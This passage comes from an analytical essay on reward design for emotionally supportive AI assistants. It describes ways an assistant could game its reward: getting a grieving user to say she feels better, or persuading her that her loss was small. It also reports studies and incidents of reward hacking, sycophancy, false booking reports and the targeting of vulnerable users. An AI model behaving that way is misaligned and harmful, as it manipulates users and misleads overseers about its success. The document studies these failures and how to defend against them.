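The largest gain is on EMPA, which follows a simulated user through a whole conversation, though the size of the gain varies considerably with the judge model. On SentientBench, the rubric's weights and criteria both needed to change during the conversation. The score for RLVER with CARE fell from 91.4 to 64.2 when the weights were equal at every turn, and to 41.6 when the weights changed but the same six criteria were used throughout.

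Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also compared replies from RLVER, MICA and the RLVER version of CARE, without knowing which system wrote each one. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time and each of the others about 24%.

### What the preferences teach

The gains are good evidence that a reward should change with the conversation, but they aren't evidence that CARE has learned which emotions are appropriate, because neither formula includes the emotion a person should have. The rubric writer learns which reply annotators will prefer at a given point. In terms of the table at the start of this section, its data come from strangers, but they judged replies rather than feelings.

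Many of the preferences may have little to do with feelings. In one published pair, the user remarks that buying a game online is easier than going to a shop. The preferred reply agrees that it saves time and energy, and asks whether the user has a game in mind. The rejected one names two online marketplaces and asks whether the user wants a new game or an old one. The exchange involves no emotion, and another three annotators could easily have chosen differently.

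Huang and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. Three people choosing between two replies always produce a majority, even if they choose at random. In AttuneBench, pairs of raters agreed on the better reply 57.6% of the time on average, and their kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. If CARE's annotators agreed as often, about 64% of the labels would rest on a two-to-one vote. Such disagreement may partly explain why the trained rubrics recovered human preferences only moderately well. They scored the preferred reply higher in 59.4% of the 166 pairs held back from training and lower in 29.1%, with ties in the rest.

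One of the example rubrics concerns a person who feels awkward about contacting an old friend. A criterion called "Validate the Feeling of Awkwardness" gives low scores to replies that dismiss or ignore the feeling and high scores to replies that make the person feel accepted. The scores don't depend on whether the awkwardness is warranted. This does no harm here, because nearly everyone would feel awkward in that situation. But if a man who had bullied a colleague felt unfairly treated, the same kind of criterion would reward the chatbot for validating his resentment.

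CARE doesn't have to do this. In another case, a parent takes a son's withdrawal as proof of personal failure. The rubric puts most weight on affective empathy, but a reply that gently disputes the parent's interpretation gets nearly full marks. So a reply that corrects a mistaken feeling can earn a high reward if the rubric allows it, which is more likely if annotators have preferred such corrections in the past.

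CARE also learned sensible timing from preferences. Before preference training, the rubric writer put cognitive empathy first at almost every turn. Afterwards, it put affective empathy first until around the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. A mourner who is furious with the hospital would first get sympathy and later get help working out what the staff had done. Many friends would respond in the same order, and the later help is likely to make her anger fit the facts.

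A developer who wanted appropriate emotions could keep most of this setup and change the question it asks annotators. Annotators would see the full facts, including what the hospital did, and choose the reply more likely to leave the woman with feelings that match those facts. The rubric writer would then learn to reward something closer to F(s). But the annotators would have to predict her reaction as well as judge it, so they might agree even less than people who only say which reply they like.

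### Subtracting reward for matching the user's mood

A developer who distrusts annotators can correct the reward by hand. Jiao and colleagues do, because they think annotators are part of the problem. An adult who compares two replies to an anxious teenager will tend, in their view, to choose the one that validates the anxiety over the one that questions it, without ever seeing whether the teenager learns to cope. They offer this as an argument and don't test it. Their remedy is to penalise replies whose sentiment is too similar to the user's:

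R_stoic = R_helpful − λ × max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

The user's message is x and the reply is y. E, a sentiment model trained on tweets, turns each into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar the two lists are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relationship. Jiao and colleagues propose 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ as a theoretical baseline and report no experiment with these values. This τ is a different quantity from the τ in CARE. A reply can have a similarity of up to 0.3 without a penalty, and a perfect match loses 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A chatbot gains nothing more by taking the opposite mood than by staying neutral.

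Suppose the mourner writes that she misses her mother and that the house is too quiet. One reply says how sad that sounds and asks what her mother was like. Another briskly lists local bereavement services. With invented scores for helpfulness and similarity, the penalty reverses their order:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Similarity | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her sadness | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
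| Lists services | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.76 |

Her sadness fits her situation, so a reply that matches it is responding to something real. Suppose instead that a teenager writes that everyone at school hates him, on the evidence of one unanswered message, and the chatbot agrees that this is terrible. The similarity could again be 0.90 and the penalty again 0.06. This time the penalty is deserved, but the formula treats both cases the same because it uses only the wording of the message and the reply. It would also penalize a chatbot for being delighted for someone who had just passed an exam. And it would not penalize a chatbot that cheerfully assured an unhappy bully that he had done nothing wrong, since the two moods differ.

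A penalty of at most 0.07 matters only when replies otherwise score similarly, and Jiao and colleagues propose using it with two other components. One is a second model that checks replies against written principles, such as separating feelings from facts, which could treat the mourner and the teenager differently. The other would estimate how agitated the user is. The chatbot would respond with ordinary warmth below a threshold, but above it would stop using emotional language and rely on evidence.

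That last component would make matters worse for the mourner, because she is most likely to cross the threshold when her grief is strongest. Jiao and colleagues concede that a system trained to be neutral could miss acute distress and respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and they call for safety rules that take over in a crisis. But a woman crying two weeks after her mother's death may not count as being in crisis, and she would then get the list of services.

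## How a learned target can be satisfied without being met

To train an assistant on any of the four targets, a developer has to estimate what people feel, want or approve of. For the fit target, a judge model might read a conversation and estimate how sad the person is and how much sadness would fit their situation. Training rewards the assistant when the two estimates agree. If e is the person's real sadness and f is the fitting amount, the developer wants to shrink |e − f|, but training shrinks |ê − f̂|, the gap between the judge's estimates. The estimated gap can close while the real gap stays the same or widens.

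### Fooling the measurement and changing the person

The woman whose mother died two weeks ago has a sadness level of 9 when 7 would be appropriate, so the gap is 2. If an assistant comforts her honestly and her sadness falls to 7, the measured gap and the real gap both close.

An assistant can also lower the measured sadness without changing how the user feels. Suppose it ends every conversation by telling her that she sounds much better, and she agrees out of politeness. The judge reads her last message and rates her sadness at 7, when it is still 9.

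The assistant can also close the measured gap by changing how she sees her loss. Suppose it persuades her that the loss was small, because her mother was old and they had seldom talked lately, and her sadness drops to 3. A judge that reads only the conversation now estimates 3 as fitting, because she describes the loss as minor, and the measured gap is 0. But her mother's death is as great a loss as before, so 7 still fits and the real gap is 4, twice what it was when she first wrote.

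An assistant could even change only the standard and leave her feelings as they are. If it dwelt on how shocking the death was until the judge estimated that 9 was fitting, the measured gap would again be 0.

| What the assistant does | Her sadness | Judge's estimate of her sadness | Judge's estimate of what fits | Measured gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
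| Comforts her honestly | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets her to say she feels better | 9 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Persuades her the loss was small | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Makes the death sound worse | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the fitting level depends on facts the assistant can't change, such as what the woman's mother did for her, and not on what the woman cares about.

The wanted-emotion target has the same weakness. She feels 9 and wants to feel 5, a gap of 4. The assistant can close the gap by helping her feel 5, or by convincing her that a devoted daughter would want to feel all of her grief. If she comes to want 9, the gap is 0 and she is as sad as before. Both measurements are accurate, so the assistant would still score as successful on a better questionnaire. Changing what she wants is not always manipulation. A bereavement counsellor may help a client stop fighting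 her grief, which also raises the level she wants without changing the level she feels.

The positive-emotion target has no separate standard for an assistant to shift, but the assistant can still coax cheerful messages out of people or lower their expectations. Under the endorsement target, the assistant may have changed the person who later looks back and approves. If a language model predicts her verdict, the assistant can also exploit that model's errors.

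Honest comfort earns the same reward as the tricks in the table, so training will favour whatever works most often. Suppose honest comfort closes the gap in 40% of conversations and leaves it at 2 in the rest, so the measured gap averages 1.2. Suppose also that trying to get her to say she feels better works in 80% of conversations, so the measured gap averages 0.4. Training would then teach the assistant to seek those statements, although the real gap would stay at 2 instead of averaging 1.2.

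### Gains that depend on the test

Nobody can observe the real gap, so evidence of gaming has to be indirect. One warning sign is a score that rises steeply on tests that resemble the training and hardly at all on others. Huang and colleagues, who developed the changing rubrics of CARE, published enough results to look for this pattern. They tested several models, all trained from the same small model, on three benchmarks, with three language models from different companies as judges.

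Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits flaws in its reward. *RLVER* presents the simulated user's emotion score as a remedy because the score is easier to interpret than a learned reward model's output. Developers benefit from being able to read the simulator's reasons for each change in mood. But a language model still produces the score, and an assistant trained on it could still exploit patterns in how that model scores.

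With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, RLVER's training raised the score on SentientBench from 9.14 to 46.53. On EQBench3 it raised the score only from 42.53 to 44.23, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs. SentientBench uses the same kind of simulated user that supplied RLVER's reward, while EQBench3 tests models on role-play and transcript analysis.

The table gives each trained model's score minus the untrained model's score. Kardia-R1 is another emotional-support model, trained on rubric scores. "CARE" here means the version built on RLVER.

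| Trained model | Judge | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +37.4 | +1.7 | +10.7 |
| RLVER | Gemini-2.5-Pro | +45.6 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| RLVER | GPT-5.5 | +33.0 | −0.1 | −3.8 |
| Kardia-R1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +16.3 | −13.8 | −4.0 |
| Kardia-R1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | +19.1 | −19.5 | −3.2 |
| Kardia-R1 | GPT-5.5 | +31.6 | −8.0 | −11.2 |
| CARE | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +82.3 | +13.4 | +80.4 |
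| CARE | Gemini-2.5-Pro | +91.3 | +16.2 | +67.6 |
| CARE | GPT-5.5 | +64.6 | +5.6 | +15.5 |

RLVER's gains are almost entirely on SentientBench, whichever model judges it. On EMPA, which tests whole conversations, RLVER scores higher than the untrained model under one judge and slightly lower under the other two. Kardia-R1 gets better at SentientBench and worse at everything else.

A narrow gain may still be real, since a small model could learn to comfort people without learning to explain why a character in a transcript is upset. Narrow training can also damage skills it doesn't exercise, which might account for Kardia-R1's losses. And point changes on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, since the untrained model starts at 9 on SentientBench and 43 on EQBench3 under the DeepSeek judge.

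CARE does better on all three benchmarks, but the size of its gain on EMPA depends heavily on the judge. It scores 95.77 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.54 under Gemini-2.5-Pro and 38.44 under GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same family as the judge that gave the highest score, scored CARE's replies during training, so CARE may partly have learned to produce replies that DeepSeek models rate highly.

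Other results weaken that suspicion. GPT-5.5 seems to use a narrower part of the scale, since it gave the untrained model 22.97, more than either of the other judges did, and gave MICA, the best earlier method, only 25.42. On SentientBench, CARE's highest score came from Gemini, not DeepSeek. All three judges also placed both versions of CARE above every other trained model in the comparison. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, CARE's warmth score on EQBench3 fell from 9.65 to 7.78 while its overall score rose, which would be unexpected if the model had only learned to be effusive.

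People also preferred CARE's replies, but the annotators compared single replies in 50 conversations, so their choices don't confirm the gains over whole conversations. There is fairly good evidence that RLVER's gain is narrow, but only weak evidence that CARE has gamed its judge.

### Replies that exploit a judge

It is easier to catch a model exploiting a judge when there is a right answer to compare the model's output with. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict the next line of everyday conversations written by people. Another copy of the model judged each prediction, giving up to 1 point for matching the meaning of the real line and up to 1 for including all its information.

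The judge's scores climbed throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering, but the model got worse at its task. The average log-probability it gave to the real lines, where closer to zero is better, fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 after training without reasoning and −10.2 after training with it. Two people also compared the model's lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, while the models trained with the judge won no comparisons.

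The trained models learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation, ask unnecessary questions, repeat recent lines word for word and offer several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. Several of these tricks could pass for sympathy in an emotional conversation. A reply that repeats a mourner's words, affirms everything and asks another question looks attentive, and a weak judge might score it well at every turn.

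The judge had seemed good enough beforehand because its scores on both criteria correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model whose scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. Such checks cover the replies a model gives before training, but not the ones it learns to give when trained to raise its score.

All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had taken no part in the training. But nobody trained a model to exploit Opus 4.5, so this doesn't show that a stronger judge would have been safe to train on. Dropping the judge and training the model to make the real human lines more probable brought the win rate to 49.75%, about even with people. A developer could similarly train an assistant on conversations with good counsellors, but the assistant would also learn their mistakes.

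### When users supply the score

People can be exploited in much the same way as judge models, as OpenAI found with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. OpenAI believes the update's new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with its other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. None of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

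OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Willison quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

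A thumbs-up can mislead a developer in either of the ways described above. If a user enjoys hearing that she was right to shout at her husband, her rating accurately reports that she liked the reply, but it is a poor measure of whether the reply was good. If the reply also changes her by making her angrier with him, she may rate the next angry reply even higher. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these two effects.

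The previous November, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in simulation how badly such training could go, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old and weak model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with political views however extreme.

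The model also learned to harm only the users who would reward it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve of an assistant that encourages their worst impulses, and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals and encouraging everyone's worst impulses gets 20, but an assistant that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. Williams and colleagues found this pattern when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable. The model identified them from cues in their background and treated the rest properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

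Another of their settings comes closer to changing the person. The user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and asks for advice. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the later conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and language models played all the users. The experiment shows that a model can learn to raise its ratings by changing what people do, but it doesn't show how often this would work on real people.

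### What researchers have found since

Later work complicates the idea that models flatter people because of human ratings, though some of it supports the idea. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases, and that datasets of human preferences reward this kind of behaviour. In a conflict between Lin and Sam, a model like that would side with whichever of them wrote in.

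But agreeing with someone isn't a fault when they are right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement as a fault, which means validating a user who needs to hear a correction or a qualification. In three large sets of human preferences, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

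The results also depended on who gave the ratings. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas annotators for Community Alignment, a five-country project designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) investigated when sycophancy appears during training. They tested three openly documented models on three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. After learning to imitate example replies, a model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after training on preferences. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

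A model that flatters may therefore have picked up the habit from its training examples rather than by learning to game a reward. These findings don't overturn those of Williams and colleagues, who started with a well-behaved model and trained it directly on the approval of the people it was talking to. Ordinary preference data, by contrast, usually comes from annotators the model knows nothing about, so the model can't learn to target their individual weaknesses.

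Written criteria can also reward flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of a small model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

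After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on its opposite and 37.89% for those trained with a neutral rubric. The gap between the first two groups was 2.95 points, up from 0.34 after 10 steps, and it grew at each check. These effects are small, and the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Results for 20 randomly chosen values were mixed. Still, supportiveness, which a developer of an emotional assistant would almost certainly put in a rubric, had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

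The same team found a larger effect without any training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, but an assistant that remembers its users has similar information and could use the same cues to work out who rewards flattery.

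### What each defence leaves open

A developer can guard against attempts to game the evaluation by using a judge that wasn't used in the assistant's training. A trick that works on one judge may not work on another, as Gandhi and colleagues saw. The protection weakens if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the assistant the new judge scores highest, since that is a form of training on the judge. Using a judge to filter the training data is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations, harmful behaviour often fell, but the booking assistant switched from lying about failed bookings to talking customers out of travelling.

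Replacing the judge does not help if the person has changed. The new judge receives the same conversation as the old one, in which the woman's emotion is at 3 and she calls her loss small, and that conversation contains no basis for rejecting the result.

Developers can also limit how hard training pushes on the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the common methods, which include combining several reward models, stopping early and penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

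P₀ × exp(r / β),

where P₀ is the reply's probability before training and r is its reward.

The effect appears in the earlier example of a model with three possible replies, where the rarest reply had the highest reward (0.64) but the lowest acceptability (0.4).

| Penalty β | Share of the worst reply | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
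| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate training on a flawed score is better here than no training or unlimited training. But the average reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell when acceptability starts to fall.

Miao and colleagues object that the usual penalty also holds back real improvement. They propose penalising only replies that look like outliers inside the reward model, compared with what the assistant wrote before reinforcement learning. They report that replies which exploit the reward stood out this way across four language models and 15 datasets. This may work well for bloated or repetitive replies, but a quiet remark that the mourner's mother had a good long life probably wouldn't look unusual.

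Such limits can reduce both fooling the measurement and changing the person, but they don't distinguish either from honest comfort. They may also take effect too late, since the model in the experiments with simulated feedback became harmful within a few rounds. Mixing in safety data didn't help much in those experiments either, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the remaining harm harder to detect.

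Fixing the standard before the conversation starts is the most direct way to guard against the assistant changing it. If the developer records 7 as fitting and 5 as wanted before the assistant's first reply, persuading the mourner down to 3 leaves a measured gap of 4, as does convincing her to want 9. But the standard then can't respond to what she learns or reveals later, which is also the problem with judging her by her initial views. She may mention in her third message that she and her mother hadn't spoken for ten years, and 7 may then be wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of a similar problem with defences against flattery, where reducing a user's influence on a model can make the model less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons.

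A developer might compromise by recording a new standard at the start of each conversation, based on the woman's own account of her loss, but small changes can then add up. Suppose each conversation brings her sadness down to the recorded level and also makes the loss seem 1 point smaller to her. If the recorded levels are 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, her sadness is 3 after five conversations, even though the measured gap between her sadness and the recorded level was 0 at the end of each one.

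Checking facts outside the conversation prevents an assistant from misleading the judge about what happened. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for their grader by labelling each user's claim as invalid, contested or impossible to verify before any model replied, so a persuasive reply couldn't alter the label. The grader's verdicts matched the human majority on 275 of 299 replies. For the mourner, the medical notes could settle whether she missed an important symptom and whether the hospital did everything it could, so this defence should work fairly well for her guilt and anger. It is less useful for her sadness, because no record shows how much her mother meant to her.

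The table sets the four defences against particular things that could go wrong.

| What happened | Judge not used in training | Limit on optimisation | Standard fixed beforehand | Facts checked outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says she feels better but doesn't | May notice | Makes it rarer | No help | No help |
| She is persuaded that the loss was small and feels 3 | No help | Makes it rarer | Catches it | Helps if the assistant used false claims |
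| She comes to want a sadness of 9 | No help | Makes it rarer | Catches it | No help |
| She is misled just enough to feel 7 | No help | Makes it rarer | No help | Helps if the assistant used false claims |

Even with all four defences in place, an assistant could benefit from her politeness. Having somebody else ask her a week later how she feels would help, unless she tells everyone she is fine.

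The assistant could also lower her sadness from 9 to exactly 7 with opinions that no record can refute, such as that her mother would have hated a fuss. She would feel the fitting amount of sadness for a poor reason, and every score would be perfect. If the raters wrongly set the standard at 5 when 7 fits, even a perfectly honest assistant would leave her 2 points from where she should be.

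## Using appropriateness as a rule instead of a score

Each of the four targets gives an assistant a reason to change what a person feels, by whatever method works most often. A developer could instead write rules for how the assistant behaves, such as telling the truth, not exploiting a person's attachment and not rushing anyone out of grief, and accept whatever feelings result. A developer who still wants to measure emotion can limit how much the assistant gains by changing what the person feels.

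### Judging the reply instead of the feeling

Under a rule of conduct, the assistant's score depends on its reply, the facts and the conversation so far, but not on e, the emotion the person ends up with. The assistant still has to notice that the mourner is sad to follow a rule about grief, but it uses this only to decide what to say, and bringing e to 7 doesn't raise its score.

Rules can separate cases that a score for feelings can't. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether her mother was in pain at the end, and it truthfully says yes. She may be just as sad as if the AI had dwelt on that pain without being asked, so a reward based only on her sadness treats the two replies alike. A rule to answer truthfully allows the honest answer and forbids an evasive one, and a rule against pressing painful details on people forbids the unprompted reply.

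Rules also fail in cases nobody foresaw. "Do not rush someone out of grief" is poor guidance when the mourner has to teach a class in ten minutes and wants to stop crying. An assistant could also obey every rule and still fail to comfort her.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which are more predictable but often don't fit the situation. For example, it worries that if a model is trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't help the person, the model might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

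Anthropic tells Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to a person who relies on it, while showing that it cares about them having other support in their life. It may appeal to emotions only in ways that are "accurate and relevant", and it shouldn't tell even white lies.

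In one of Anthropic's cases, which is close to the mourner's guilt about an early symptom, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared, but it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. Anthropic doesn't specify how guilty the owner should feel afterwards. If the mourner's doctors know that spotting the symptom would have made no difference, Claude can give her the stronger reassurance because it is true.

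OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a similar document for the models behind ChatGPT. In the October 2025 edition, every instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, but even context can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. A mourner who wants jokes can presumably get them in the same way. But OpenAI also commits to not letting its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

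OpenAI has added to its guidance on emotions over time. In early 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. The Model Spec at that time also called for a "firm sounding board" instead of constant praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside the company on the newsletter reservoirsamples, adds that the default personality should not seek emotional bonds with users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains a later update, which made it more explicit that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs.

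The table compares some of these passages with the four targets.

| Passage | Nearest target | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | Endorsement | Concerns a habit, not an emotion |
| Anthropic: appeals to emotion must be accurate and relevant | Fit | Limits what Claude may do, without requiring it to produce fitting emotions |
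| Anthropic: people should leave conversations feeling better off | Positive emotion | Comes with a warning against serving short-term interests at long-term cost |
| OpenAI: users can adapt the assistant to their needs, within limits | Wanted emotion | Covers any request, not only requests about feelings |
| OpenAI: avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs | Fit | Concerns the beliefs behind a feeling |
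| OpenAI: respect real-world relationships | None | Protects something besides the user's feelings |

Both companies therefore use several targets. This is easier with rules than with a single score, because nobody has to set numerical weights for endorsement and fit. Rules also leave the model to settle conflicts between targets, such as when an honest answer won't leave a mourner feeling better off.

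### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a general case for guidance of this kind. They argue that preferences are a poor target for an AI system that helps someone over a long period, because preferences change with time and context and depend on other people. Some preferences change because the person learns more, but others change through drift, deliberate choice or oppressive surroundings. In the latter cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so something besides preferences has to determine which the system should serve.

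Tan and colleagues propose that a system follow norms suited to its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, they start from the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants. Such an assistant would help the woman make an informed choice between a month and a year of mourning, without pretending to know which is better for her. It would let her values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so if she wanted to hurt someone on the hospital staff, it might try to dissuade her and would refuse to help.

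The same sadness can call for different responses in different roles. If the mourner asks an airline's chatbot to cancel her mother's ticket, it should probably offer brief condolences and process the refund, while a bereavement service would ask how she is. Anthropic allows a business to stop Claude from discussing emotionally difficult topics. But Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can get help elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk.

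A role gives less guidance when people disagree about what it requires. A company that markets its chatbot as a romantic partner could claim that the role permits far more attachment than an assistant should encourage. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, which would prevent the company from setting them alone. But they don't claim to have a definitive set of norms for assistants, and people would have to agree on some before a developer could train a model to follow them.

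### Acting only above a threshold

An assistant with no measure of distress might miss someone in serious trouble. A developer could keep the measure but reward the assistant for reducing distress only while it is severe. For sadness with a threshold of 8, the reward would be

−max(0, e − 8).

The assistant loses 1 point because the mourner starts at 9. It regains the point by bringing her to 8, and gains nothing more by bringing her any lower. EIBench's reward also stops rising at a set endpoint, but that endpoint is what a good conversation can realistically achieve.

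Raters need less agreement to set a threshold than to choose a fitting level. Some may think a sadness of 8 fits a mother's death and others 3, but they can still agree that 9 is too much. A threshold also gives the assistant no reason to deepen a numb mourner's grief, because she is already below it.

The drawback is that the threshold limits how much the assistant has a reason to change her emotion, but not how it does so. Suppose honest comfort brings her to 8 in 60% of conversations, and persuading her that the loss was small brings her to 3 in 90%. With either method, the remaining conversations leave her at 9. The average reward is −0.4 for comfort and −0.1 for persuasion, so training favours persuasion.

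It would be safer to use the estimate only to choose which rules apply:

1. A model estimates her sadness from the conversation.
2. If the estimate goes above 8, the assistant switches to stricter rules, such as asking whether she is safe and whether anyone is with her.
3. If the estimate falls below 6, it returns to ordinary conversation. The gap between 6 and 8 keeps it from switching back and forth at every message.
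4. The assistant earns credit for following the rules in force, and none for the fall in her sadness.

Using appropriateness as a rule instead of a score removes the direct reward for calming her down. It doesn't help a woman who says she is fine. If the stricter rules are harder to follow, the assistant could also score better by discouraging a woman in distress from saying how bad she feels.

### Giving no credit for a changed person

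A more general method comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm through deliberate influence. They suggest political beliefs as an example, and a mourner's feelings seem to qualify too. Their method doesn't reward the right state of the delicate part. It removes the system's incentive to control it:

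1. The designer separates the delicate state, Z, from the rest of the situation, S.
2. The designer chooses a default action, ideally one that a trusted system would take, and predicts how Z would develop after it.
3. For each possible action, a program calculates the reward as if the action had its usual effects on S while Z developed as it would have after the default.
4. The system takes the action with the highest calculated reward. It then observes the real Z and repeats the process.

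For a single step, with a as the action and ā as the default, the ordinary reward is r(S_a, Z_a) and the path-specific reward is r(S_a, Z_ā).

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path earns 10 points and a long one earns 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific system calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long path. A penalty for pushing would work just as well here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

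Suppose the reward in the mourner's case is her mood, scored as 10 minus her sadness, plus points for practical help. The default is a brief acknowledgement that leaves her sadness at 9. These figures are also invented.

| Reply | Practical help | Sadness afterwards | Ordinary reward | Reward with her sadness held at 9 | Reward with only her view of the loss held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief acknowledgement | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
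| Comforts her honestly | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Helps close her mother's bank accounts | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Persuades her the loss was small | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary reward is highest when the assistant persuades her that the loss was small. If her sadness is the delicate state, neither that reply nor honest comfort earns more than a brief acknowledgement. An assistant trained this way would help with the bank accounts but have no incentive to be kind.

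The last column treats only her view of the loss as delicate. Persuasion now earns no reward, because it worked by changing that view, while honest comfort is still rewarded. This seems closer to what a developer would want, but the honest answer about her mother's pain loses points again because her sadness counts toward the reward. A reward that held her sadness fixed at 9 would not have penalized that answer.

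Deciding what belongs in her view of the loss is also hard. If it includes her mistaken belief that she missed an important symptom, the assistant gets no credit for easing her guilt by correcting that belief. The developer would have to hold her values fixed but not her factual beliefs, and a thought like "we had hardly spoken lately" involves both.

The last two columns are hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, though a simulation can supply them. A developer could simulate a user whose view of the loss stays the same whatever the assistant argues, but the result would depend on how realistic that user was. The simplest default they suggest is to assume that the delicate state doesn't change, which works for short periods but not for a year of grief.

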